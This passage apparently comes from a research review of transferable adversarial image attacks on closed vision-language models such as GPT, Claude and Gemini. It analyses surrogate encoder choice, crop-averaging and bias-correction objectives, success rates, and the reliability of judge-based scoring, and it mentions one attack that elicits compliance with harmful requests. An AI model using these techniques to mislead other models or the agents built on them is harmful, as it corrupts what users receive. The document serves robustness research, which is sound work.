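| L/14 | – | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
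| L/14 LAION | 0.44 | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| B/16 | 0.44 | 0.43 | – | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| B/16 LAION | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 | – | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| B/32 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 0.49 |
| B/32 LAION | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | – |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer between different patch sizes is the hardest kind. The safest way to check this is to compare scores within a column, where the target encoder is the same, because unrelated images can get higher similarity scores from one encoder than from another. In the B/32 column, the other patch-32 model scored 0.58, and no surrogate with smaller patches scored above 0.39. The LAION B/32 column has a similar gap, with 0.49 for the other patch-32 model and at most 0.34 for surrogates with smaller patches.

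The other columns don't show this barrier. Against the LAION B/16 model, the best surrogate was a patch-32 model (0.61), while the other patch-16 model scored 0.53. Against the two L/14 models, a surrogate with the same patch size was no better than the best patch-16 model. The matrix therefore supports the narrower conclusion that perturbations made on small-patch encoders transfer poorly to large-patch encoders.

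Patch-14 and patch-16 surrogates scored about the same against patch-32 models, which suggests that misaligned patch grids are not the main obstacle to transfer. Misalignment could matter because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, moving an image even slightly changes the content of every patch and, with it, the gradients. In a 224-pixel image, every line of a 32-pixel grid is also a line of a 16-pixel grid, but a 14-pixel grid and a 32-pixel grid share only the edges. If misalignment were the main obstacle, the patch-16 surrogates should therefore have done much better than the patch-14 ones.

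Another possible explanation for the one-way barrier is the encoder's first layer. A 32-pixel colour patch contains 3,072 values, which a base-sized transformer compresses into 768 numbers. At least three-quarters of the independent ways of changing such a patch therefore have no effect on the encoder's output. A 16-pixel patch contains only 768 values, so it doesn't need this compression. Much of a perturbation made on a patch-16 model may therefore have no effect on a patch-32 model, while the reverse is less likely. None of the experiments described here tested this explanation.

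How a surrogate was trained also matters. CLIP surrogates attacking DINOv2 encoders had the lowest scores in the matrix, 0.09 to 0.27, so a difference in training method reduced transfer more than a difference in patch size did. DINOv2 surrogates did better against the CLIP models, scoring 0.21 to 0.45. Training data had a smaller effect. Averaged over all the other encoders, the LAION versions of B/16 and B/32 scored 0.37 and 0.40, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 for OpenAI's versions.

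### Tests with two surrogates

Zhao and colleagues used what they call a heuristic procedure to choose encoders, because testing every combination on commercial models would have been too expensive. They first excluded DINOv2-L and BLIP-2 because perturbations made with them transferred poorly. This was somewhat inconsistent, because they kept CLIP L/14, which had a slightly lower average than BLIP-2 (0.30 against 0.32).

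They then tested four pairs of surrogates, each with a single patch size, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Finally, they tried six ways of adding two more encoders to the patch-32 pair. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Surrogates | Patch sizes | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B, DINOv2-S | 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| CLIP G/14, L/14 | 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
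| Both B/16 | 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Both B/32 | 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Both B/32, both B/16 | 16, 32 | 99% | 68% | 90% |
| Both B/32, LAION B/16, G/14 | 14, 16, 32 | 99% | 73% | 93% |
| Both B/32, B/16, G/14 (final set) | 14, 16, 32 | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| Both B/32, DINOv2-B, G/14 | 14, 32 | 97% | 65% | 93% |
| Both B/32, B/16, DINOv2-B | 14, 16, 32 | 98% | 63% | 96% |
| Both B/32, B/16, DINOv2-S | 14, 16, 32 | 97% | 59% | 90% |

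The fairest comparison is between the B/16 pair and the B/32 pair. Each contains one OpenAI model and one LAION model of the same base size, so the main difference is the patch size (16 versus 32 pixels). Switching from B/16 to B/32 raised success from 16% to 70% on Claude 3.7, but lowered it from 96% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 91% to 59% on Gemini. Both pairs have two surrogates, so the number of surrogates can't explain these changes.

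The result may mean that Claude 3.7 has an encoder with large patches, but Anthropic has not published the design, and there are other explanations. For example, a service may shrink an image before encoding it, which would favour coarser perturbations.

The DINOv2 results are a second reason not to call an encoder a good or bad surrogate without naming the victim model. DINOv2-B was almost useless against LLaVA, yet two DINOv2 encoders reached 91% on GPT-4o. The attack on LLaVA used only one surrogate and half the perturbation budget. But the attack on GPT-4o was targeted, which is harder than the untargeted attack on LLaVA and would normally lower the score.

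### What mixing patch sizes gained

Mixing encoders mostly protected the attacker against choosing the wrong pair of surrogates, and added almost nothing if the attacker already had the right pair. The set with both B/16 and both B/32 models combines two of the tested pairs, and on each victim it did about as well as the better of the two. The combined set reached 99% on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude and 90% on Gemini, compared with 96%, 70% and 91% for the better pair.

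The same holds for the final set. It reached 67% on Claude, compared with 70% for the patch-32 pair, a difference of three images in 100. No four-model set beat the best pair by more than 5 points on any victim. But the best pair was different for each victim, so an attacker who doesn't know which pair to use has good reason to combine several.

Success rates near 100% can hide improvements in the quality of the match, as they do for the final set on GPT-4o. With that set, GPT-4o's descriptions contained every target keyword in 40% of cases, compared with 24% for the best pair and 28% for the best of the other four-model sets. The final set also led on Claude, with 11% against at most 9% for the others, but was level with them on Gemini.

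The six mixed sets differ less than the pairs do, reaching 97 to 99% on GPT-4o, 59 to 73% on Claude and 90 to 97% on Gemini. All six contain the patch-32 pair, which probably explains why none of them failed on Claude. The set without patch-14 encoders did nearly as well as the final set, so the experiment is much clearer evidence for including some large-patch encoders than for covering every patch size.

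### Encoder family and input size

*Omni-Attack*, which makes a model answer questions about an image wrongly, takes almost the opposite approach to patch size. Its best-performing surrogates were all large encoders with 14-pixel patches. They came from two families, CLIP ViT-H/14 and SigLIP ViT-SO400M/14, and included versions built for larger input images. The paper uses other encoders, including DINOv2, only in comparisons.

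An encoder resizes the picture to its own input size before cutting it into patches, so the share of the picture's width that a patch spans depends on the input size as well as the patch size. A 14-pixel patch spans about 6% of the width at an input size of 224 pixels, but less than 4% at 378 pixels. A 32-pixel patch spans 14% at 224 pixels. *Omni-Attack* therefore does vary the scale of its patches relative to the picture, but toward finer patches rather than coarser ones.

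The attack also creates variety within each surrogate. At every step, it randomly skips some of the encoder's layers and drops some of its patches, and it gives each surrogate a differently cropped, padded or compressed view of the picture. A random crop changes how much of the picture each patch covers, and padding shifts the picture relative to the patch grid. These changes may have some of the same effect as using encoders with different patch sizes, as M-Attack-V2 does.

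In tests where the victim had to read text in an image, *Omni-Attack* succeeded in 38.5% of cases on GPT-4o and 19.5% on Claude 3.5 at epsilon 16. The lower figure for Claude is consistent with the weak results of patch-14 surrogates on Claude 3.7. But *Omni-Attack* used a different version of Claude, a different task and 1,000 steps, so the comparison does not show that a patch-32 surrogate would have helped.

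### Adversarially trained surrogates

Attackers can also choose a surrogate for its own resistance to attack. Developers can increase this resistance through adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to mislead it. Among image classifiers, a model that is harder to fool can be a better surrogate. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon found that slightly robust classifiers, trained to resist only very small perturbations, made much better surrogates for targeted attacks than ordinary classifiers. The benefit extended even to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

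The likely reason is that ordinary classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that other models don't use. A little adversarial training reduces that reliance, so the surrogate's gradient points toward features that more models use. Too much robustness can weaken the attack, because fooling a very robust surrogate may require larger changes than the perturbation budget allows.

This finding does not carry over automatically to vision-language models, whose encoders learn mainly from captioned images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, developed a test that bears on the question, although their main subject is defence. They asked whether a robust encoder still organises images as CLIP does. To find out, they fitted a linear map W that translates the robust encoder's features into CLIP's embedding space, by minimising

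average over images x of 1 − cos( E_CLIP(x), W · E_robust(x) )

They then measured how well the translated features identified the contents of images under a weak attack (epsilon 1). The best results came from AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two large encoders adversarially trained on captioned web images. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet, which are closer to the classifiers in the 2021 study, did noticeably worse.

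If a good surrogate is one that resembles the victim, an attacker should prefer a robust encoder trained on captioned images to a robust ImageNet classifier. FARE and Sim-CLIP are also candidates, since their developers fine-tuned CLIP to resist attacks while keeping its embeddings close to the originals. These suggestions are inferences from how the encoders represent images, and a transfer test could contradict them.

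Attacks also succeed less often when the victim uses a robust encoder. When Qian and Kang replaced the encoder in one of their shopping agents with Robust-CLIP, the success rate of their attack fell from 82% to 58%. With an encoder trained using another method, AdPO, it was 53%. Malik and colleagues trained a LLaVA-type model around a robust encoder from the start, instead of swapping one into a finished model. Under strong attacks, this improved the accuracy of answers by 11.7% over the swapped-in encoders. As developers adopt robust encoders, the ordinary CLIP models in most surrogate sets may come to resemble their victims less.

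### Whether a tuned set suits the next victim

The main objection to careful selection is that a set chosen for one generation of models may suit the next one badly. M-Attack-V2's final set is open to this objection because Zhao and colleagues chose it by its results on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker under the strict threat model could not have seen those results. Choosing the best of six sets on the same victim models also tends to overstate the winner's advantage, since part of its lead may be luck.

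Newer models provide a fairer test, and there the set still worked, but the pattern of success changed. It reached 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 95% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% on Grok 4.7. On OpenAI's models, it went from 99% on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude had been the hardest of the three victims during selection, and the GPT-6 models were the hardest afterwards. (The judge changed between the two sets of tests as well, so small differences mean little.)

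The encoders that would have helped most against the new victim models were not the ones that had worked best against the old models. Zhao and colleagues started from the patch-32 pair largely because of Claude 3.7, but success on Claude Sonnet 5.5 is now too high to show whether the pair is still needed. DINOv2-B was left out of the final set, yet adding it together with InternVL3-1B raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points.

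The transfer matrix between open encoders was a poor substitute for testing surrogates on the victims, though relying on it alone would avoid tuning on them. The LAION B/32 model had the highest average score in the matrix, and OpenAI's B/32 was close to the middle. Together they were the best pair on Claude 3.7 and the worst on both GPT-4o and Gemini, so a high average over public encoders is weak evidence of transfer to a particular hidden encoder.

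The case for careful selection is therefore strongest when the attacker knows the victim's encoder, which an outsider usually doesn't. Without that knowledge, it is safer to use a few surrogates that differ in patch size and training, in case any one of them is a poor match for the victim. A company testing its own model can use the model's real encoder as the surrogate, as the attacks on LLaVA did, and so measure a threat that tests with public CLIP models may underestimate.

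## The case for improving the attack objective

The third view is that the attack objective matters most. Its supporters argue that earlier attacks failed because their gradients carried little meaning that other models share, and that a larger perturbation budget or a longer run would not have helped.

AttackVLM is the clearest example. Li and colleagues raised its epsilon from 4 to 16 and, in a separate test, varied its step size from 0.25 to 2. In both tests, it succeeded on at most 3% of images against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or Claude 3.5. M-Attack reached 95% on GPT-4o, but some of that gap comes from M-Attack using three surrogate encoders where AttackVLM used one.

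### What failed perturbations have in common

Li and colleagues looked at images that had failed to mislead commercial models. The images came from AttackVLM, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, which trains a generator in advance to produce perturbations. The perturbation values were spread almost evenly over the permitted range, as random noise would be.

The victims also often described the failed images vaguely, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Gemini 2.0 did so for 45% of the failed AttackVLM images and about 75% of those from the other two attacks. For GPT-4o, the figures ranged from 6% to 21%. The paper concludes that the perturbations disturbed the victim without showing it anything recognisable, and that an attack needs to carry details of the target as well as a general resemblance to it.

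The vague answers are stronger evidence for this conclusion than the even spread of pixel changes. The distribution doesn't show where the changes are, so a perturbation could contain a clear shape and still have evenly spread values.

### Matching crops instead of whole images

AttackVLM compares the whole altered picture with the whole target at every step. M-Attack compares a random crop of the altered picture with a random crop of the target and picks new crops at each step, so the perturbation has to work in many different framings.

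The crops must overlap, so that successive steps reinforce one another, but each should also include some new area. Crops covering 50 to 100% of the picture meet both conditions. With crops of 10 to 40%, success fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5. Large crops nearly always include the centre and often miss the corners, so the perturbation concentrates in the middle, where the main object usually is.

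Li and colleagues compared four versions of the attack, which cropped both images, only the source, only the target, or neither. The version that cropped neither produced the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the victims. Its high similarity is unsurprising, because the researchers measured similarity between whole images, which this version maximises. An attacker who used surrogate similarity to choose among the four versions would have picked the one that succeeded least often against the victims.

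The tests also showed that cropping the source was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the source worked fairly well too, but changing its colours did not.

The paper attributes the benefit of cropping to local detail. Another possible explanation is that whole-image matching puts the same pixels in the same patches at every step, which lets the perturbation exploit the exact position of the surrogate's patch grid. Cropping, rotating and shifting all prevent this, while changing colours does not. But the first three also remove part of the picture, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

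The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. The argument is that matching parts of images can reach a lower alignment cost than matching whole images, so the attack will be stronger. But that cost is also computed on the surrogate, and the experiment showed that a better surrogate score does not necessarily improve transfer.

### Why the gradient changes when the crop moves

Zhao and colleagues designed M-Attack-V2 to fix a weakness in M-Attack. In the area that both source crops covered, the gradients of successive steps were almost orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity close to zero over 200 runs.

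With the target fixed and only the source crop changed, gradient similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap between the two source crops (their shared area divided by their combined area) dropped below 0.8.

The paper explains this by the way a vision transformer processes an image:

1. When the crop moves, each patch contains different pixels.
2. Self-attention, the mechanism through which patches exchange information, spreads these changes to every other patch. The gradient changes across the whole image as a result.
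3. The gradient is also spiky, with very large values at a few pixels and small ones elsewhere. If the spikes move by even a few pixels, two similar patterns no longer line up.

The gradient of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed much more consistent when the crops overlapped heavily. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the image instead of cutting it into fixed patches, so this comparison supports the explanation.

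Cropping the target adds a second source of instability. At every step, M-Attack takes a new source crop, which changes the view of the picture it adjusts, and a new target crop, which slightly changes the embedding it optimizes toward.

### Averaging over several crops

M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of K source crops (ten by default) at each step. The paper splits the gradient from crop k into two parts:

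gₖ = μ + ξₖ

Here μ is the average gradient over all possible crops, and ξₖ is the part peculiar to crop k. Averaging keeps μ and lets the peculiar parts partly cancel. Let σ² be the average squared length of ξₖ, and ρ the average correlation between the peculiar parts of two different crops. The variance of the averaged gradient then satisfies

variance ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

To prove this, Zhao and colleagues expand the square of the sum of the K peculiar parts. The expansion has K terms that pair a crop with itself, each averaging σ², and K(K − 1) terms that pair different crops, each averaging at most ρσ². Dividing the total by K² gives the bound, which can be rearranged into the earlier formula for an ensemble of correlated surrogates, with crops in place of models.

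The table below works the bound out for an assumed correlation of 0.05, in units of σ².

| Crops (K) | First term | Correlation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

Ten crops remove about 85% of the variance. Adding ninety more removes only another 9% of the original variance, and no number of crops can bring the bound below 0.05.

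The correlation term measures noise that the crops have in common. The paper interprets it as a useful direction that the crops share and that averaging preserves, but the calculation has already subtracted the shared direction, μ. One likely source of the common noise is the target, because the attack compares all ten crops in a step with the same randomly altered target images. Averaging over more source crops cannot remove that noise.

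In M-Attack-V2, the similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2. A rough calculation shows that averaging could account for this. If the noise is independent from step to step, the expected similarity is about

|μ|² / ( |μ|² + σ²/K )

If |μ|² is one-fortieth of σ², this gives 0.02 for one crop and 0.2 for ten. On these assumptions, the direction common to all crops accounts for only about 2% of a single-crop gradient's squared length. The estimate is rough because M-Attack-V2 also changed the targets and the surrogates.

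### Auxiliary targets and momentum

The second change concerns the target. Instead of cropping it heavily, M-Attack-V2 retrieves two similar pictures from a large photo collection and uses them as auxiliary targets. If the target shows a child eating cake, the auxiliary images might show other children eating. At each step, the program alters all three pictures only mildly, with a crop of at least 90%, a possible flip and a rotation of up to 15 degrees. The loss for each source crop is

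loss against the target + (λ/P) · sum of losses against the auxiliary images

where P is the number of auxiliary images (2) and λ is their combined weight (0.3). The aim is to represent the target's general content by several nearby points in embedding space, and so avoid relying on one image or on crops that may miss the main object.

The paper supports this with upper bounds on how far each method can move the goal from the original target embedding. The bound for heavy cropping grows with the distortion of the pixels. The bound for auxiliary images is a small distortion term plus the distance between those images and the target, so it is smaller only if the retrieved images are similar enough to the target. Even then, a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the goal actually moves less. The attacker also needs a collection of images to search, which M-Attack doesn't require.

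The third change is momentum, here a running average m of the gradients:

m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

If the noise in successive gradients is independent, this average has about one-nineteenth the variance of a single gradient, and it requires no extra gradient computations. Its drawback is that the older gradients were computed on slightly earlier versions of the image. Adam also scales each pixel's step, which keeps a few spikes in the gradient from dominating the update.

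### Results

Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 image pairs, at epsilon 16 and with 300 steps for M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. The table gives the attack success rates. AttackVLM's figures are the best of three runs with different surrogates. FOA-Attack extends M-Attack by matching groups of patches as well as whole embeddings.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
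|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| SSA-CWA | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| AnyAttack | 28% | 19% | 22% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 24% | 85% |
| FOA-Attack | 44% | 45% | 22% | 87% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 76% | 97% |

Every attack used the same epsilon, so the perturbation budget can't explain the differences. But M-Attack-V2 differs from M-Attack in its surrogate set as well as its objective.

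A component ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of M-Attack-V2 while keeping its surrogates, isolates the other changes better.

| Version of M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58% | 68% |
| One source crop per step | 44% | 57% |
| One source crop, no auxiliary targets | 32% | 49% |
| No momentum | 46% | 70% |

Averaging over crops added 14 points on Luna and 11 on Astra. With only one source crop, the auxiliary targets added a further 12 points on Luna and 8 on Astra. Momentum added 12 points on Luna but made no clear difference on Astra.

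These gains are not much larger than the variation between runs. The complete attack scored 58% on Luna in the ablation and 76% in the main comparison. On Astra, it scored 68% in the ablation and 60% in the main comparison. Removing both crop averaging and auxiliary targets lowers the score substantially on both victim models, so this is the most reliable result. The effect of momentum alone is much less certain.

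Two other tests suggest that momentum can matter more than the ablation implies. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Adam with a plain sign update, success fell from 67% to 46% on Claude 3.7, but only from 99% to 98% on GPT-4o. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which introduced FRA-Attack, adding momentum raised the attack's average success rate on three commercial models from 38% to 60%. In M-Attack-V2, averaging over ten crops may leave less noise for momentum to remove.

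Yuan and colleagues also compared the older attacks on 1,000 image pairs, with M-Attack-V2's auxiliary images switched off. M-Attack succeeded in 23% of cases on GPT-5.4 and M-Attack-V2 in 38%. On Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 49% and 65%. These rates can't be compared directly with those from the earlier tests of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2, because Yuan and colleagues' judge required a similarity score above 0.5 rather than 0.3. The two attacks ranked in the same order, though, and M-Attack-V2 kept a clear lead without the auxiliary images.

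### Correcting for a surrogate's peculiarities

Averaging over crops removes noise that varies between views, but not a bias that the surrogate shows in every view. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this bias with DeBias-Attack, an untargeted attack that makes an image and its caption appear not to match.

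The researchers computed perturbations on images with almost no content, namely random noise and the average of all images in a dataset. When added to ordinary photographs, these perturbations still worked against the surrogate, a CLIP vision transformer. They transferred relatively well to another CLIP model but poorly to ALBEF and TCL, which combine images and text differently. Since the starting images showed almost nothing, the researchers inferred that the perturbations mainly exploited peculiarities of the surrogate and similar models.

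DeBias-Attack uses such a perturbation to estimate the bias. At each step, it computes a main gradient g from the ordinary attack and a reference gradient r from the perturbation made on the nearly empty picture. It evaluates both on the original photograph, then subtracts most of the part of g that points along r:

c = max( g · r, 0 ) / |r|²

corrected gradient = g − β · c · r

The constant β sets the strength of the correction. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, c is zero and g is unchanged. The attack then adds the corrected gradient to the current image's gradient and uses the sign of the sum to determine the update.

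In one test with ALBEF as the surrogate, an attack counted as successful if the correct caption no longer ranked first for the image. Against the CLIP vision transformer, the attack succeeded in 57% of cases without the correction and 70% with β at 0.9. On TCL, which resembles ALBEF more closely, success fell slightly, from 93% to 92%. This fits the theory that a bias shared by two related models helps an attack transfer between them. However, the best value of β is suspiciously precise, since success on the CLIP model fell to 64% at 1.0, and the researchers had tuned β on the same models they used as victims.

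The same images, made at epsilon 8 in 8 steps, also reportedly succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5, compared with 59% and 53% for an earlier attack, SA-AET. An attack counted as a success if the model's description matched the picture less well than the average description of an unaltered picture did. By that standard, roughly half of all unaltered pictures would probably count as successes. The rate on the open model BLIP-2 was 10.5%, well below that, so the improvement over SA-AET is more informative than the success rates.

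FRA-Attack corrects the gradient with a fixed filter, so it doesn't need to estimate any surrogate's bias. Yuan and colleagues argue that the part of a gradient specific to one surrogate is mostly fine detail. They therefore split the gradient into spatial frequencies and multiply each by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the smoothest pattern to 1 for the finest. Removing the filter lowered the success rate from 45% to 39% on GPT-5.4 and from 77% to 73% on Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it from 51% to 53% on Gemini 3 Flash. A fixed filter may therefore suit some victim models better than others.

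### Choosing which parts to match

In later work on how crop matching represents detail, Yuan and colleagues point out that neighbouring patches are highly correlated, so a crop's embedding mostly repeats information already in the whole image's embedding. FRA-Attack adds a second objective that compares the features of individual patches, using only the components that vary sharply from patch to patch.

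IAU-FOA, a successor to FOA-Attack, groups patches instead. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) sort each image's patches into ten clusters and look for the closest overall match between the clusters of the altered image and those of the target. In the simplest version, every cluster must be matched in full, even a patch of sky with no counterpart in the target. They argue that these forced matches follow accidental similarities in one surrogate, so IAU-FOA relaxes the requirement for clusters without a good match.

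They also prove that, under certain conditions, matching clusters in this way improves alignment with the victim more than treating all pairs of clusters equally. One condition is that gradients from correct matches already point in a direction that helps the attack on the victim, while gradients from wrong matches point away from it. This condition assumes most of what a theory of transfer would need to explain. The theorem also applies only to the simplest version of the matching, without the relaxation that IAU-FOA introduces.

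### The cost of a better objective

A better objective often needs more computation per step, which makes it harder to tell whether the objective or the extra computation caused the improvement. M-Attack-V2 computes 40 gradients per step, compared with three for M-Attack. IAU-FOA averages over five copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance, so with five surrogates it needs 25 gradients per step. DeBias-Attack maintains three perturbations and needs at least four gradients per step with a single surrogate.

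Part of M-Attack-V2's advantage could therefore come from extra computation that M-Attack might have used for more steps. In the step tests, M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack after 500, but its 100 steps required 4,000 gradients, compared with 1,500 for M-Attack's 500. An equal comparison with a standard 300-step run of M-Attack-V2 would give M-Attack 4,000 steps. A version of M-Attack-V2 with two crops took only about 9% longer than M-Attack and still outperformed it, which is some evidence that the objective helps without much extra running time.

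Even the best objectives depend heavily on having several surrogates. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP encoders with a single ViT-B/16, every attack became much weaker. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack-V2 fell from 38% to 7% and FRA-Attack from 45% to 6%. On Claude Opus 4.6, M-Attack-V2 fell from 65% to 13% and FRA-Attack from 77% to 23%. With one surrogate, FRA-Attack did worse on both models than the older M-Attack did with three, which reached 23% on GPT-5.4 and 49% on Claude Opus 4.6.

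## How success is measured and how uncertain the figures are

Most of the targeted success rates in the previous sections come from a language model comparing two short texts. The procedure in the M-Attack papers and most later ones has four steps:

1. The victim describes the altered image.
2. The same victim describes the target image.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads both descriptions and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. It does not see the images.
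4. The attack counts as a success if the score passes a fixed threshold.

### The threshold

The M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 papers set the threshold at 0.3. Shahgir and colleagues set it at 0.5, although they gave their judge the scoring instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for M-Attack. Under those instructions, a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, while 0.3 to 0.5 means only the same general theme. If the target is a birthday cake, "a table of food at a party" could pass at 0.3 and fail at 0.5.

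Li and colleagues rescored two attacks at several thresholds, using 1,000 images:

| Threshold | AnyAttack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, GPT-4o | AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded about twice as often as AnyAttack at 0.3 and more than seven times as often at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, the order of the two attacks reversed, though the gaps were small.

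The success rates at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 were identical, so the judge gave no scores between them. Because the scores cluster at a few values, a small change in the threshold can reclassify many images or none. When the threshold was raised from 0.3 to 0.4, a quarter of all the images stopped counting as successes for M-Attack on GPT-4o.

### The judge

Shahgir and colleagues measured how much the reported success rate depends on the judge by having two models score the same captions. The attack was PRAFAttack (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*), which matches features from the surrogates' middle layers as well as their final embeddings. Its average success rate across six open victim models was 72.6% with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge and 82.4% with GPT-6.1 Terra. On ObjectNet, a harder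 collection of photographs, the rates were 53.6% and 68.6%.

The two judges largely agreed about which captions were closer to the target. Across 36,000 caption pairs, their scores had a correlation of 0.937. But GPT-6.1 Terra's scores were 0.116 higher on average, so with a fixed threshold, some attacks that narrowly fail under the other judge count as successes under GPT-6.1 Terra.

The choice of judge affected comparisons between attacks much less. When Shahgir and colleagues started PRAFAttack from a perturbation produced by SPARK, their trained generator, the success rate rose by 3.7 points under one judge and 2.9 under the other, and the average score rose by 0.029 and 0.028. The average score is steadier because it needs no threshold.

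In some experiments, the choice of judge hardly matters. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) describes an attack that gets models to comply with harmful requests. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 82.0% when GPT-4o was the judge and 81.1% when Seed 2.0 scored the same answers. This small difference is mildly reassuring about M-Attack-V2, where GPT-6.1 Sol is both a victim and the judge. *Grounding-Driven Attack* avoided having a model judge its own answers by using a judge with a different architecture from the victim's.

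Different judges can also make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels in tests of harmful text and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average and tended to overstate attack success. Comparing two captions is probably easier, so the finding may not fully apply to it.

### What keyword matching adds

For the keyword matching rate (KMR), people label each target image with a few words, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model checks the victim model's description for those words or near-synonyms. The lowest of the usual cut-offs is a quarter of the keywords, which amounts to at least one match. Li and colleagues checked 20% of the outputs by hand.

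The keyword matching rate (KMR) measures how much of the target image's content appears in the victim model's description. M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o, but only 13% of the descriptions contained every keyword. The descriptions usually conveyed the main content of the target but missed some of the detail.

Some keywords match by chance, so even an ineffective attack can score well above zero at the most lenient cut-off. In one of the M-Attack-V2 paper's tests, AttackVLM had no successes on GPT-6 Luna by the judge's score, but 13% of the descriptions contained at least one keyword.

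Labelling by hand is slow, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the keywords for 900 of the 1,000 targets in their largest test of M-Attack-V2. On the 100 targets that people had also labelled, the two sets of keywords led to the same verdict for 87 to 93% of images, depending on the cut-off. The overall success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points.

### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a sample of images differs by chance from the rate on all such images. If the true rate is p and the sample has n image pairs, about 95% of measurements fall within

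p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

If the true success rate is 60%, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 percentage points with 100 pairs and 3.0 points with 1,000. Using ten times as many pairs makes the interval only about three times narrower.

A comparison of two attacks includes the sampling error of both. If each has a true success rate of 60% and researchers test them on separate samples of 100 pairs, the measured rates can differ by 14 points by chance. With 1,000 pairs each, they can differ by about 4 points. Most of the component tests and surrogate comparisons in the previous two sections used 100 pairs.

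The formula works badly for success rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval works better there, and for 98 successes in 100 attempts it gives a range of 93% to 99%.

Wang and colleagues tested PRAFAttack on 1,000 pairs and used 100 random pairs for their ablations. On GPT-5.4, the complete attack succeeded in 60.8% of cases in the large test and 69% in the small one. Success rates on the other four victim models in the ablation were also 5 to 7 points higher in the small test. An unusually easy sample raises every result measured on it. All five models were tested on the same easy images, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than agreement across five separate samples would be.

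### One attack measured several times

The M-Attack-V2 paper gives a rare view of how much a result varies when the settings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues ran several experiments that each included the standard version of the attack, with epsilon 16, 300 steps and the same four surrogates. Its success rates were:

| Experiment | Pairs | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
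|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 100 | 60% | 61% | 76% | 98% | 95% |
| Step-size test | 100 | 69% | 69% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Budget test | 100 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |
| Larger sample | 1,000 | 53% | 52% | 61% | 97% | 88% |

On Astra and Luna, the complete attack's results in the component ablation, discussed in the previous section, are identical to those in the budget test, including the keyword rates. The two sets of results are probably one measurement reported twice.

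No setting stated in the paper explains why the three 100-pair rows differ. The paper gives one random seed for all experiments, and the second row uses the default step size. The researchers regenerated some images on different GPUs, but they mention this only for the 1,000-pair test and the step-count tests.

Randomness in the victim model's answers partly explains these gaps. The researchers queried the commercial models with default sampling, so a model picks its words partly at random and can describe the same image differently each time. In the worst case, where all 100 images have the same chance of success and each query is an independent draw, two runs with a true rate of 67% would differ by more than 13 points only about one time in 20. The largest gaps on Astra and Sol, 9 and 8 points, are well within that range.

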